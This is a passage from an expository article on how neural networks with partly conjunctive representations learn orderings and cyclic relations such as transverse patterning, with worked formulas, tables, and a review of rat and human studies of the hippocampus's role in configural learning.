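Here *r* is a ranking score and *t* is a pair signal, which changes sign when the items swap places. The score differences still add up to zero around any loop, but the pair signals don't have to, so they can supply the positive total that a cycle needs.

The pair signal is zero for pairs outside the training set. If A and C never appeared together in training, the unit for "A and C" was never active. A nonzero weight on that unit would have increased the penalty without reducing the training error, so the best weight is zero. Gradient descent gives the same result, because the weight starts at zero and its gradient is zero while the unit is inactive. The network therefore compares the items in untrained pairs by their scores alone, and the results are all consistent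 with a single ranking.

Lippl and Stachenfeld proved a general version of this result for inputs with any number of components. On a new input, such a model can only add up values for the components and combinations that appeared in training, so it can't learn some simple relations. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group, D, E and F belong to another, and the network's output should be positive for two items in the same group and negative otherwise. The network can memorise any set of training pairs. But if (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new, it can't get all four right. The first two outputs should be positive and the last two negative, but the first two have the same sum as the last two because both sums contain the same four item contributions. An order avoids this problem because differences between item scores can represent it.

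### What the weight penalty favours

Many combinations of scores and pair signals fit the same training data. For example, the network could learn that A beats B by giving A a higher score, by storing a signal for the pair, or by doing some of each. The weight penalty determines which combination it learns. Cheng and Lippl show that the penalty is proportional to

*C* = 2/(1 − α) · Σ*r*² + (1/α) · Σ*t*²,

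where the second sum counts each pair once, regardless of order. The two factors come from the activity of the units. A weakly active unit needs a large weight to make a given contribution to the output, and the penalty grows with the square of that weight. When α is small, the pair units are weakly active and pair signals are expensive. When α is close to 1, the same is true of scores. With α = 0.2, a squared score costs 2.5 and a squared pair signal costs 5.

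Training then minimises the squared error, again counting each pair once, plus ρ*C*. The regularisation strength ρ is the original penalty 1/*c* divided by κ_s − κ_d. This division makes penalties comparable between networks whose hidden units differ in overall activity.

A network with α = 0.2 that learns only one result, A > B, with no regularisation, must output exactly 1.

| Solution | *r*(A) | *r*(B) | *t*(A, B) | Cost |
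|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Pair signal only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cheapest mixture | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The mixture has the smallest penalty because squaring penalizes one large contribution more than several small ones. For a single result, the pair signal's share of the output is always α. A network with α = 0.2 therefore stores a fifth of the result in the pair signal, even though item scores could represent all of it.

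Lippl and Stachenfeld call this effect a memorization leak, because the network stores part of a general rule as memories of particular examples. In their addition example, each item stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, and the model learns the sums of all pairs that include a zero. With α = 0.2, it gets all the trained sums right but gives only two thirds of the correct value for new pairs. For 3 and 4, it returns about 4.7 instead of 7. During training, the model stored the other third in pair signals, which are zero for new pairs.

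At α = 0, the network cannot use pair signals, so it can only rank items. At α = 1, it cannot use scores and becomes a lookup table, which can learn any set of results but outputs 0 for every new pair.

### How a ranking emerges from an ordered list

Between these extremes, a network could in principle learn the neighbouring pairs of an ordered list mostly as separate memories, with scores in no useful order. This doesn't happen, as Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, showed. They found that minimising the size of the weights leads models with fixed, partly conjunctive representations to generalise transitively. Cheng and Lippl, whose theorem extends this result to lists with an exception, give the scores for a plain list of *n* items as

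*r*(*j*) = sinh((½(*n* + 1) − *j*)λ) / [sinh(½(*n* + 1)λ) − sinh(½(*n* − 1)λ)].

Here *j* is the item's position from the top, and λ is the positive number for which cosh λ = (1 + ρ)/(1 − α). The functions are sinh *x* = (e^*x* − e^(−*x*))/2 and cosh *x* = (e^*x* + e^(−*x*))/2.

With five items, A to E, α = 0.2 and no regularisation, cosh λ = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so λ = ln 2. The denominator is sinh(3 ln 2) − sinh(2 ln 2) = 3.9375 − 1.875 = 2.0625. A's score is 1.875/2.0625 = 0.909 and B's is 0.75/2.0625 = 0.364. C's score is 0, D's is −0.364 and E's is −0.909. The table shows how these scores and the pair signals combine. The remaining pairs mirror the ones shown, so C > D has the same values as B > C.

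| Result | In training? | Score difference | Pair signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B | yes | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| B > C | yes | 0.364 | 0.636 | 1 |
| A > C | no | 0.909 | 0 | 0.909 |
| B > D | no | 0.727 | 0 | 0.727 |
| A > D | no | 1.273 | 0 | 1.273 |
| A > E | no | 1.818 | 0 | 1.818 |

All the new pairs have positive margins, including B versus D, although B and D have the same win-loss record in training.

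The scores depend on how much of each result is left for its pair signal to supply. At the optimum, an item's score equals (1 − α)/(2α) times the difference between the total pair signal for its wins and the total for its losses. With α = 0.2, the multiplier is 2. A only wins, so its score is 2 × 0.455 = 0.909. This high score supplies part of A > B, so the pair signal for A > B is smaller than the one for B > C. B's win therefore counts for more than its loss, and its score is 2 × (0.636 − 0.455) = 0.364. C's win and loss have equal pair signals, so its score is 0. The same reasoning from the bottom of the list gives D and E their negative scores.

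The network doesn't rely on scores alone because combining them with pair signals gives a lower penalty. Scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 would fit all four training results without any pair signals, but their penalty would be 2.5 × 10 = 25. Storing the four results only as pair signals would give a penalty of 4 × 5 = 20. The mixture in the table has a penalty of 10.9. Over the four training pairs, the pair signals supply 55% of the output, compared with 20% for a single result, because a long ranking requires large scores at its ends.

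The margins also resemble how people and animals perform on this task. Among the new pairs, they grow with distance, and A > C and C > E have larger margins than B > D, which is the same distance apart, because they include an end item. Neighbouring pairs don't follow the distance pattern because their pair signals raise their margin to 1, above the 0.727 for B > D. Cheng and Lippl (2025) describe a similar memorisation effect in earlier transitive inference research.

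A higher α reduces the scores but doesn't change their order. The following values are for five items without regularisation.

| α | *r*(A) | *r*(B) | Margin for B > D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.147 (ReLU) | 1.089 | 0.464 | 0.928 |
| 0.2 | 0.909 | 0.364 | 0.727 |
| 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| 0.8 | 0.112 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.8 the model still answers B versus D correctly, but the margin is only 0.022, so a learner with noisy inputs would be close to guessing. The theory therefore predicts that inference is correct for every α below 1 but reliable only when α is fairly low.

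Regularisation also reduces the margins on a plain list. With α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2, the scores of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The output falls from 1 to 0.7 for A > B and to 0.6 for B > C, because regularisation allows some error in exchange for smaller weights. The margin for B > D falls to 0.4. No finite penalty can reverse the order, because sinh is an increasing function, so the scores always decrease down the list.

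In longer lists, the scores get closer together towards the middle. With nine items, α = 0.2 and no regularisation, the first five scores are 0.994, 0.491, 0.234, 0.094 and 0, each at most about half the one before. Item 1 beats item 9 by 1.99, but item 4 beats item 6 by only 0.19.

The ranking doesn't depend on the hidden layer. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues applied ordinary least squares to the same kind of task, without assuming that the items have an order. The method learned scores that put the items in order, and it chose between two items by subtracting their scores. In the network, this ranking comes from the item units, and the hidden layer's nonlinearity adds the pair signals. When the items form a plain list, the training results contain no cycle to store, so the pair signals only reduce the margins on new pairs.

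## Learning a pure cycle: what the model predicts and what animals and people do

When the trained pairs form one complete cycle, as in transverse patterning, Cheng and Lippl's network gives every item a score of 0 and stores each pair's result in a separate signal. Psychologists had a similar idea about animals decades earlier, and used the task to test whether memory for combinations depends on the hippocampus, a deep brain structure that people need to remember events.

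### The solution for a pure cycle

Suppose the network trains equally often on A > B, B > C and C > A. If we replace A with B, B with C and C with A, we get the same three results. Ridge regression has only one best solution, so the replacement can't change the scores, and all three items must have the same score. A shared score has no effect on the output but adds to the penalty, so all three scores are 0.

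That leaves only the pair signals. A signal *t* for a pair's winner adds (*t* − 1)² to the error and ρ*t*²/α to the penalty, and the total is smallest at

*m* = α/(α + ρ).

This is the network's margin on every trained pair. With α = 0.15 and ρ = 0.1, the margin is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, so the network gets every pair in the cycle right.

| α | No regularisation | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
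| 0.05 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.147 (ReLU) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Regularisation shrinks the margin but never reverses it, because *m* is positive whenever α is above 0. But in lists that contain both an order and a loop, regularisation can reverse a margin.

The same formula applies to longer cycles. In a cycle of five items, the five trained pairs have a margin of *m*. The other five pairs are untrained and have no right answer. Their output is 0, which favors neither item, because their items have equal scores and no pair signal.

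This five-item cycle adds one result, E > A, to the ordered list A to E, and that result removes the whole ranking. With α = 0.2 and no regularisation, training on the list gave A a score of 0.909, and B beat D by 0.727. Adding E > A to the training set reduces both numbers to 0. The weight penalty rises from 10.9 to 25, because fitting the cycle takes five pair signals of 1, each of which adds 5 to the penalty.

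A cycle also takes longer to learn. The pair (A, B) has the label +1, but it shares one item with (A, C) and the other with (C, B), which both have the label −1. What the item units learn from one pair therefore cancels what they learn from the others, and only the pair units help the network learn the cycle. These units account for a fraction α of the squared activity, so under gradient descent the error on a cycle shrinks at α times the rate for pairs with no items in common. With α = 0.15, the cycle takes almost seven times as long.

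### Configural learning

Psychologists write the transverse patterning task as A+B−, B+C−, C+A−, where a plus marks the rewarded choice. They call learning about single items elemental, which corresponds to the network's additive code, and learning about combinations configural, which corresponds to its conjunctive code. Transverse patterning requires configural learning.

In 1989, Robert Sutherland and Jerry Rudy proposed that the hippocampus is necessary for forming configural representations. Bussey, Warburton and colleagues (1998), in *Fornix Lesions Can Facilitate Acquisition of the Transverse Patterning Task*, explain that such theories are attractive because damage to the hippocampus disrupts memory for events in people and for places in rats, and both events and places can be seen as combinations of elements.

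After several contrary results, Rudy and Sutherland revised the theory in 1995. In the new version, areas of the cortex outside the hippocampus hold the configural representations, and the hippocampus makes them easier to tell apart from the representations of their elements. They thought transverse patterning required this help from the hippocampus. In the network, this roughly corresponds to the hippocampus raising α.

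The use of configural codes may also depend on experience. Alvarado and Rudy (1992) studied transverse patterning in rats in *Some Properties of Configural Learning*, and *Flexible Configural Learning of Non-Linear Discriminations and Detection of Stimulus Compounds* cites their results as evidence that rats can change how they process combinations. College students also seem to switch to a configural strategy when they meet ambiguous pairs, even if item values would be enough. Cheng and Lippl's network can't make this kind of switch because its hidden layer, and therefore α, stays the same throughout training.

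### Conflicting results in rats

Alvarado and Rudy tested the hippocampal theory in two studies in 1995. Rats swam towards one of two large cards hanging over a pool, and the correct card marked the way out of the water. Training began with A against B, then added B against C, and finally C against A. In both studies, rats with hippocampal damage did worse than healthy rats on the full cycle.

Bussey and colleagues got the opposite result with a touchscreen. They destroyed the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the hippocampus to other parts of the brain, in eight rats and gave eight others sham surgery. The rats touched coloured shapes with their noses to earn food, and had to get 80% to 85% of their choices right before moving to the next stage. Both groups began the full cycle at about 55% correct. After 48 sessions of 90 trials, the rats with lesions had reached 78% and the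 controls 60%. The controls were still at chance on C against A, while the rats with lesions were above chance on all three pairs.

The surgery had clearly affected the hippocampal system. The same rats performed at chance in a maze where they had to alternate between two arms, and they were slower than controls to find a hidden platform in a pool. Bussey and colleagues concluded that learning about places is not simply a kind of configural learning.

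In a second experiment, 17 other rats trained on all three pairs from the start. The rats with lesions again tended to learn faster, but the difference over all of training was not statistically significant. They finished ahead of the controls on C against A. The controls averaged 64% at the end of 96 sessions. The two experiments are good evidence that fornix lesions don't impair this version of the task, but weaker evidence that they improve it.

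Differences in method may explain the conflict with the swimming-pool studies. Alvarado and Rudy moved every rat to the next stage after a fixed number of sessions. The rats with hippocampal damage were already behind on the simpler stages, so they started the cycle at a disadvantage. Bussey and colleagues also suggest that rats may have treated the large cards as landmarks, which would make the task a test of spatial memory.

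A fornix lesion also differs from damage to the hippocampus itself, which has other connections. McDonald and colleagues reported in 1997 that injecting toxins into the hippocampus can disrupt configural learning in cases where fornix lesions don't. But one of the toxins they used can kill cells outside the hippocampus, so that result is ambiguous too.

Other configural tasks haven't settled the question. In negative patterning, an animal earns a reward for responding to either of two stimuli alone but not to both together. *Intact negative patterning in rats* (2000) reports that lesions that reliably impair spatial learning don't reliably impair performance on this task, and that earlier experiments often lacked controls for simpler explanations, such as a general tendency to respond too much. In the 2000 study, rats learned negative patterning normally after lesions of the fornix or of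 two areas of cortex near the hippocampus.

### How the rats compare with the network

The touchscreen rats found the cycle much harder than its parts. The controls needed fewer than three sessions on average to learn A against B, and about 11 more to master both that pair and B against C. After 48 sessions on the full cycle, they were only slightly above chance. The network also learns cycles slowly, but the comparison is loose because the number of trials per pair changed from stage to stage.

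The first session of each new stage shows what the rats had learned about single items. A network with α = 0.15 and ρ = 0.1 that has trained only on A > B scores A at 0.39 and B at −0.39. C is new and scores 0, so the network wrongly ranks C above B. The control rats were near chance on this pair, which suggests that they had learned to approach A but not to avoid B. The rats with lesions did worse, as they would if they had learned about both items, so on this measure they were more like the network than the controls were.

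When the network has learned A > B and B > C, its scores rank the items A, B, C. Its output for C against A is then −1.26, so it starts the last stage with a strong preference for the wrong item. Both groups of rats began that stage very accurate on one pair, near chance on another and well below chance on the third. Scores alone can produce this pattern. If A and B both score 1 and C scores 0, B beats C, A ties with B, and A wrongly beats C. Bussey and colleagues suggest that all the rats first tried an elemental solution, and that those with lesions were better at giving it up.

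Animals may be strongly inclined to rank items. Cheng and Lippl cite a 2022 experiment in which animals settled on a ranking even though the feedback on their choices was random.

### People with memory disorders

Healthy adults can learn transverse patterning with little difficulty, especially when the experimenter introduces the pairs in stages. Rickard and Grafman (1998), in *Losing Their Configural Mind*, tested four patients with amnesia. The patients learned a control task that didn't require configural learning but failed transverse patterning even after extensive practice. Matched participants without amnesia easily learned both.

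Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, found that the patients had deficits on both spatial and non-spatial configural tasks. This is evidence against a proposal, based on mixed results in rodents, that the hippocampus is critical only for spatial combinations. Other researchers found that hippocampal damage impairs transverse patterning in monkeys.

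A natural explanation for patients passing the control task but failing the cycle is that they have lost memory for combinations in particular. Reed and Squire argued in 1999 that the failure is instead a special case of poor memory for two-choice tasks in general. Cheng and Lippl's model helps explain why these accounts are hard to tell apart. When pairs share no items, such as A > B, C > D and E > F, the network's margin on each is 1/(1 + ρ), regardless of α. The table compares a baseline network with two kinds of impairment.

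| Network | α | ρ | Margin on separate pairs | Margin on a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Less conjunctive code | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Weaker learning overall | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

The cycle margin depends only on the ratio of ρ to α, so dividing α by three has the same effect on it as multiplying ρ by three. Weaker learning also lowers the margin on separate pairs, but only to 0.77. A patient with a general learning problem could therefore pass an easy control task and still fail the cycle. The control task must be hard enough to reveal a moderate deficit if it is to separate the two explanations. Brain damage is not simply a change in α or ρ, but the same caution applies to the rat studies, where researchers can't tell from accuracy on the cycle alone which kind of learning a lesion has affected.

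### Brain activity in healthy people

Leirer and colleagues looked for hippocampal activity during transverse patterning in 52 healthy people aged 18 to 89. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. The participants first practised rock, paper, scissors with pictures of hands. The researchers then taught them the rule for the coloured disks and recorded their brain activity until each participant had made 120 correct choices or completed 180 trials.

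The estimated activity in the hippocampal region peaked between 130 and 220 milliseconds after the disks appeared. Its strength did not vary with age. Older participants responded more slowly but made no more errors than younger ones. In an earlier study by Driscoll and colleagues, people had to discover the correct choices by trial and error, and older adults made more mistakes and completed the task less often. Someone who has been told the rule doesn't have to learn the answers from feedback, so the two studies probably measured different abilities.

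Leirer and colleagues compared brain activity with scores on ten cognitive tests. People with better scores had significantly stronger activity for four of the tests: learning a word list, recalling it later, and both versions of a task of connecting numbers or letters in order. The *p*-values for these four ranged from 0.03 to 0.045, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons.

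The study also can't show that the activity came from memory for pairs, because Leirer and colleagues analysed only the transverse patterning trials, with no elemental task for comparison. They also had no structural brain scans of the participants, so they note that the signal may have come from tissue next to the hippocampus. Even a precise location would show only that the region is active during the task. Studies of patients are needed to test whether people need the region to learn a cycle.

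Graham and Spitzer (2025) studied how people update a ranking after some of its relations change, but their items formed a consistent order both before and after the change. Cheng and Lippl suggest combining such changes with intransitive loops in future experiments.

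## One cycle inside an ordered list: how ranking and pair memory share the work

Adding E > A to the list A > B > C > D > E puts all five items in one cycle, and the network gives every item a score of 0. Adding D > B instead creates a cycle of only B, C and D, with A above it and E below. The network still ranks A first and E last, but it scores D slightly higher than B, so the scores fall, rise and fall again down the list. The network uses only these scores to infer the results for pairs it has never seen.

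### The theorem

Cheng and Lippl proved an exact formula for the network's output on any ordered list that has one exception, an item *p* that beats an item *q* higher on the list. They number the items 1 to *n* from the top. In the five-item example, *q* is 2 (B) and *p* is 4 (D).

For a pair outside the training set, the output is

*f*(*j*, *k*) = *r*(*j*) − *r*(*k*).

For a trained pair with label *y*, it is

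*f*(*j*, *k*) = *m* · *y* + (1 − *m*)(*r*(*j*) − *r*(*k*)), where *m* = α/(α + ρ).

The output for a trained pair is a weighted average of the correct label, with weight *m*, and the score difference. This is the same *m* as the margin on a pure cycle, where all the score differences are zero and the output is just *m* · *y*. Without regularisation, *m* is 1 for any α above 0, so the network reproduces every label exactly, whatever the scores are.

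The formula also gives the size of each pair signal. Since the output is the score difference plus the pair signal, the signal must be

*t*(*j*, *k*) = *m*(*y* − (*r*(*j*) − *r*(*k*))).

The bracketed term is the shortfall, the part of the label that the scores don't account for. The pair signal supplies the same fraction *m* of the shortfall for every trained pair, inside or outside the loop.

The score differences cancel around the loop, so the average margin of the loop's pairs is exactly *m*, as in a pure cycle. The ranking can shift margin between pairs but can't change the average.

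The scores themselves have two parts:

*r*(*j*) = *r*₀(*j*) + Δ(*j*).

Here *r*₀ is the score that Lippl and colleagues derived for a plain list, and Δ is a perturbation caused by the exception. With the same λ as in the plain-list formula, the perturbation is

Δ(*j*) = (1 + *r*₀(*q*) − *r*₀(*p*)) · (*H*(*j*, *p*) − *H*(*j*, *q*)) / *N*,

where

- *H*(*j*, *k*) = cosh((min(*j*, *k*) − ½)λ) · cosh((*n* + ½ − max(*j*, *k*))λ)
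- *N* = sinh λ · sinh *n*λ + *H*(*p*, *p*) + *H*(*q*, *q*) − 2*H*(*p*, *q*).

The first factor of Δ measures how badly the plain-list scores miss the exception. The second determines how the correction spreads over the items, and *N* is a positive number that is the same for every item.

Cheng and Lippl's proof solves for the coefficients the network attaches to its trained pairs. In a plain list, each trained pair overlaps only with the pairs next to it. The equations therefore form a matrix whose only nonzero entries are on or next to the diagonal, and such a matrix can be inverted with a known formula. The exception overlaps with up to four other trained pairs, so the proof solves for its coefficient separately, then adds its effect to the plain-list solution. For a short list, the cost function from the network's weight penalty gives the same answer with much less algebra.

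### Removing the pair signals from the calculation

Take one trained pair and let *d* be the winner's score minus the loser's. If we hold the scores fixed, the pair signal *t* affects only this pair's squared error and its own penalty:

(*d* + *t* − 1)² + (ρ/α)*t*².

The best choice is *t* = *m*(1 − *d*), as in the theorem. Substituting it back leaves ρ/(α + ρ) · (1 − *d*)². Every trained pair has the same factor in front, so we can divide the whole cost by it. The scores then minimise

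Σ(1 − *d*)² + *g* Σ*r*², where *g* = 2(α + ρ)/(1 − α).

The first sum runs over the trained pairs and the second over the items. The conjunctivity factor and the regularisation strength enter only through *g*, so *g* alone determines the entire ranking. The λ in the theorem satisfies cosh λ = 1 + *g*/2. Without regularisation, the same expression holds with ρ = 0.

*A physical model for efficient ranking in networks* (De Bacco, Larremore and Moore, 2017) introduced SpringRank, a ranking method that treats each result as a spring between the winner and the loser. Each spring is at rest when the winner is exactly one unit above the loser. An optional extra spring pulls each item towards zero. The ranking scores are the positions with the lowest total energy, and they equal the network's scores if the extra springs have strength *g*.

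SpringRank infers hierarchies from data such as fights between animals or universities hiring each other's graduates. In several datasets it predicted the direction of unseen results more accurately than the Bradley–Terry model. Its predictions use only the items' positions. In Cheng and Lippl's network, predictions also depend on the compression of each spring, which equals the shortfall on that pair. The network stores a fraction *m* of this shortfall as the pair signal.

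### The five-item case

At the minimum, *g* times each item's score equals the total shortfall on its wins minus the total shortfall on its losses. Symmetry reduces these five equations to two. If we turn the list upside down and reverse every result, A and E swap places, B and D swap places, and the training set stays the same. The scores must therefore satisfy *r*(E) = −*r*(A), *r*(D) = −*r*(B) and *r*(C) = 0.

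A has one win, over B. B has one win, over C, and two losses, to A and D. Their balances are

- (*g* + 1)*r*(A) − *r*(B) = 1
- (*g* + 4)*r*(B) − *r*(A) = −1.

Solving the first equation for *r*(B) and substituting it into the second gives

- *r*(A) = (*g* + 3)/(*g*² + 5*g* + 3)
- *r*(B) = −*g*/(*g*² + 5*g* + 3).

With α = 0.2 and no regularisation, *g* = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the denominator is 5.75. The scores are 3.5/5.75 = 0.609 for A, −0.5/5.75 = −0.087 for B, 0 for C, 0.087 for D and −0.609 for E. The table shows how the scores and pair signals produce the five trained results.

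| Result | Score difference | Pair signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B | 0.696 | 0.304 | 1 |
| B > C | −0.087 | 1.087 | 1 |
| C > D | −0.087 | 1.087 | 1 |
| D > E | 0.696 | 0.304 | 1 |
| D > B | 0.174 | 0.826 | 1 |

The score differences around the loop are −0.087, −0.087 and 0.174, which add up to zero. The pair signals add up to 3, so the cycle comes entirely from them. For B > C and C > D, the scores favour the wrong item, so the pair signal has to be larger than 1 to correct them. The exception, D > B, needs a smaller pair signal than either of these ordinary neighbouring results because the scores already favour D.

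Outside the loop, item scores supply about 70% of each result. The pair signal supplies the remaining 0.304, which is the memorization leak that Lippl and Stachenfeld described. This leak is smaller than in the plain list, where it was 0.455 for A > B. B's score is lower here, so the gap between A's and B's scores is wider and the scores supply more of the result.

A against E is the only untrained pair in this list with an expected answer. The network answers correctly with a margin of 0.609 + 0.609 = 1.217, compared with 1.818 in the plain list. In a five-item list with the exception in the middle, this margin is positive for every α below 1 and every finite ρ, because *g* + 3 can't be negative. The margin isn't guaranteed to be positive in longer lists.

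Four other pairs are also new but have no expected answer. The network favours A over C by 0.609 and A over D by 0.522, so the margin falls with distance, whereas in the plain list it rose from 0.909 to 1.273. Cheng and Lippl pointed out in 2025 that scores that rise through the loop should disturb the usual advantage for distant items, and they proposed testing this in people. Comparing A with C and with D would be a simple version of that test.

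We can check the solution by comparing its penalty with those of other ways to fit the same five results. With α = 0.2, the penalty is 2.5 times the sum of the squared scores plus 5 times the sum of the squared pair signals.

| Scores of A, B, C, D, E | Score penalty | Pair penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-list scores: 0.909, 0.364, 0, −0.364, −0.909 | 4.79 | 21.03 | 25.83 |
| No ranking: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
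| Best flat loop: 0.667, 0, 0, 0, −0.667 | 2.22 | 16.11 | 18.33 |
| Optimum: 0.609, −0.087, 0, 0.087, −0.609 | 1.89 | 16.15 | 18.04 |

Keeping the plain-list scores would incur a larger penalty than giving up the ranking and memorizing all five results. These scores put B well above D, so D > B would need a pair signal of 1.727. Most of the reduction in the penalty comes from giving the items in the loop equal scores. Letting the scores rise from B to D lowers it by only a further 1.6%, but the network finds the exact minimum, so even this small reduction changes the order of the scores.

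### How the exception changes the plain-list ranking

The plain list puts D 0.727 below B, but the exception's target for D over B is 1. The gap is 1.727, which is the first factor in the formula for Δ. The network closes 0.901 of this gap by moving the scores of B and D, and the pair signal for D > B supplies the remaining 0.826.

| Item | Plain-list score | Change from the exception | New score |
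|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.909 | −0.300 | 0.609 |
| B | 0.364 | −0.451 | −0.087 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.364 | 0.451 | 0.087 |
| E | −0.909 | 0.300 | −0.609 |

The theorem's formula gives the same changes. With λ = ln 2, *N* is 25.07, and the difference between the two *H* terms is −4.36 for A and −6.54 for B. Multiplying these by 1.727 and dividing by 25.07 gives −0.300 and −0.451.

A is not part of the exception, but its score falls too. When B falls, the spring between A and B exerts less upward force on A, so the pull towards zero brings A down until the two forces balance again. A falls two thirds as far as B.

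In a list of nine items, the disturbance fades with distance. The scores below are for Cheng and Lippl's standard task, where item 6 beats item 4, with α = 0.2 and no regularisation. Items 6 to 9 have the same scores as items 4 to 1, respectively, but with the opposite sign.

| Item | Plain-list score | Change from the exception | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | −0.055 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 0.491 | −0.083 | 0.408 |
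| 3 | 0.234 | −0.152 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.094 | −0.298 | −0.204 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change roughly halves from item 4 to item 3 and again from item 3 to item 2, then shrinks more slowly near the end of the list. The exception therefore affects the items next to it most. Those items also had the smallest plain-list scores, so item 3 loses about two thirds of its score while item 1 loses 6%.

The exception widens margins within each outer section, because Δ decreases down the list there. It narrows margins between sections, because it lowers the items above the loop and raises the items below it. In the nine-item example, adding the exception to the training set raises the margin for item 1 over item 3 from 0.760 to 0.857 and lowers the margin for item 3 over item 7 from 0.468 to 0.163. Cheng and Lippl proved the decrease in Δ after their 2025 paper, which described the exception's effect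 as a second ranking that runs counter to the first and concluded that margins would shrink across the task.

### Why the scores rise inside the loop

Cheng and Lippl explain the rise with a simplified version of the problem, in which the network uses pair signals only inside the loop, so scores alone must represent the other trained results. In the five-item list, A must score exactly 1 more than B, and D exactly 1 more than E. By symmetry, only one score can be chosen freely. If D scores *x*, then B scores −*x*, A scores 1 − *x* and E scores *x* − 1.

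Two solutions mark the extremes:

- The squared scores are smallest at *x* = 0.5. The scores are 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and −0.5, so A and B are centred on zero, and so are D and E. This makes the scores rise by a full unit from B to D.
- The squared pair signals are smallest at *x* = 0. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, and each pair in the loop has a signal of 1. This makes the loop flat but leaves A and E far from zero.

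The sum of the squared scores is 2*x*² + 2(1 − *x*)², and the sum of the squared pair signals is 3 + 6*x*². Starting from a flat loop, a small *x* lowers the first sum by almost 4*x* and raises the second by 6*x*². If *x* is 0.01, the first sum falls by 0.0396 and the second rises by 0.0006. A small enough *x* therefore always reduces the total penalty, provided the penalty on pair signals is not infinitely larger than the penalty on scores.

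Combining the two sums with their weights in the penalty gives the best value, *x* = 2α/(3 + α). It is close to 0 when α is small, because pair signals then add a lot to the penalty, and it approaches 0.5 as α approaches 1. At α = 0.2 it is 0.125. The full solution gives a smaller value, 0.087, because the network can also use pair signals for A > B and D > E. A then doesn't have to be a full unit above B, so lowering B helps less.

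In longer lists, the smallest scores make the loop rise much more steeply. With nine items, centring each outer section and its neighbouring loop item on zero gives items 1 to 4 the scores 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and items 6 to 9 the same scores in the same order. The loop would then rise by 3, from −1.5 at item 4 to 1.5 at item 6. The actual rise is 0.408, a compromise much closer to the flat solution.

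The springs give the size of the rise directly. Each item above the loop has a pull towards zero equal to *g* times its score, and the chain of springs passes the combined pull down to the first loop item. The items below the loop push its last item up by the same amount. If the loop has three items and lies in the middle of the list, its own springs and the pull towards zero resist this push, and the balance is

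rise on each side of the middle item = push/(3 + *g*).

In the five-item list, the push is 0.5 × 0.609 = 0.304, and dividing it by 3.5 gives 0.087. In the nine-item list, the three items above the loop have a total score of 1.429, so the push is 0.5 × 1.429 = 0.714, and dividing it by 3.5 gives 0.204. The loop is steeper in the nine-item list because more items push on it, although the loop itself hasn't changed.

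Win–loss records also help explain the direction of the rise. In the plain list, B and D each have one win and one loss. The exception gives D a second win and B a second loss. Counting only wins minus losses would give A and D a total of +1, C 0, and B and E −1.

Tournament organisers face a related problem when teams play different opponents, because a win–loss total ignores how strong the opponents were. *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (Csató, 2015) examines the generalized row sum, a method that starts from the win–loss total and adjusts it for the opponents' results, their opponents' results and so on. The method's equations are the same as the network's, apart from an overall scale, if the adjustment strength is 1/*g*.

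When *g* is large, the adjustment is weak and the scores are nearly proportional to the win–loss totals, so D's score comes close to A's. As *g* approaches 0, the adjustment gets stronger and the method becomes ordinary least squares, which gives the three loop items equal scores because each has one win and one loss within the loop. Between these limits, D's score is *g*/(*g* + 3) times A's, which is 1/7 of A's score at *g* = 0.5 and 2/5 at *g* = 2. Setting *g* = 2 corresponds to the Colley matrix, a method based on adjusted winning percentages.

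### Conjunctivity, regularisation and the shape of the ranking

The next table shows the five-item scores without regularisation. The rise is D's score minus B's.

| α | *g* | *r*(A) | *r*(B) | Rise from B to D | Margin for A > E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.147 (ReLU) | 0.345 | 0.691 | −0.071 | 0.142 | 1.381 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.609 | −0.087 | 0.174 | 1.217 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.294 | −0.118 | 0.235 | 0.588 |
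| 0.8 | 8 | 0.103 | −0.075 | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rise is largest at α = 0.46 and then shrinks, because all the scores approach zero as the network turns into a lookup table. But the rise keeps growing relative to A's score. D's score is 14% of A's at α = 0.2 and 73% at α = 0.8.

Regularisation changes the ranking in the same way as a more conjunctive representation, since *g* increases with both α and ρ. A network with any given α and ρ has exactly the same scores as an unregularised network whose conjunctivity factor is

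(α + ρ)/(1 + ρ).

For example, α = 0.2 with ρ = 0.2 gives the same ranking as α = 1/3 with no regularisation. However, raising α increases memory, *m*, whenever there is some regularisation, whereas raising ρ lowers it. The following three networks all have *g* = 1, so their scores are 0.444, −0.111, 0, 0.111 and −0.444, and their margin for A > E is 0.889. They differ only on the trained pairs.

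| α | ρ | *m* | A > B | B > C | D > B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.444 | 0.611 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.556 | −0.111 | 0.222 |

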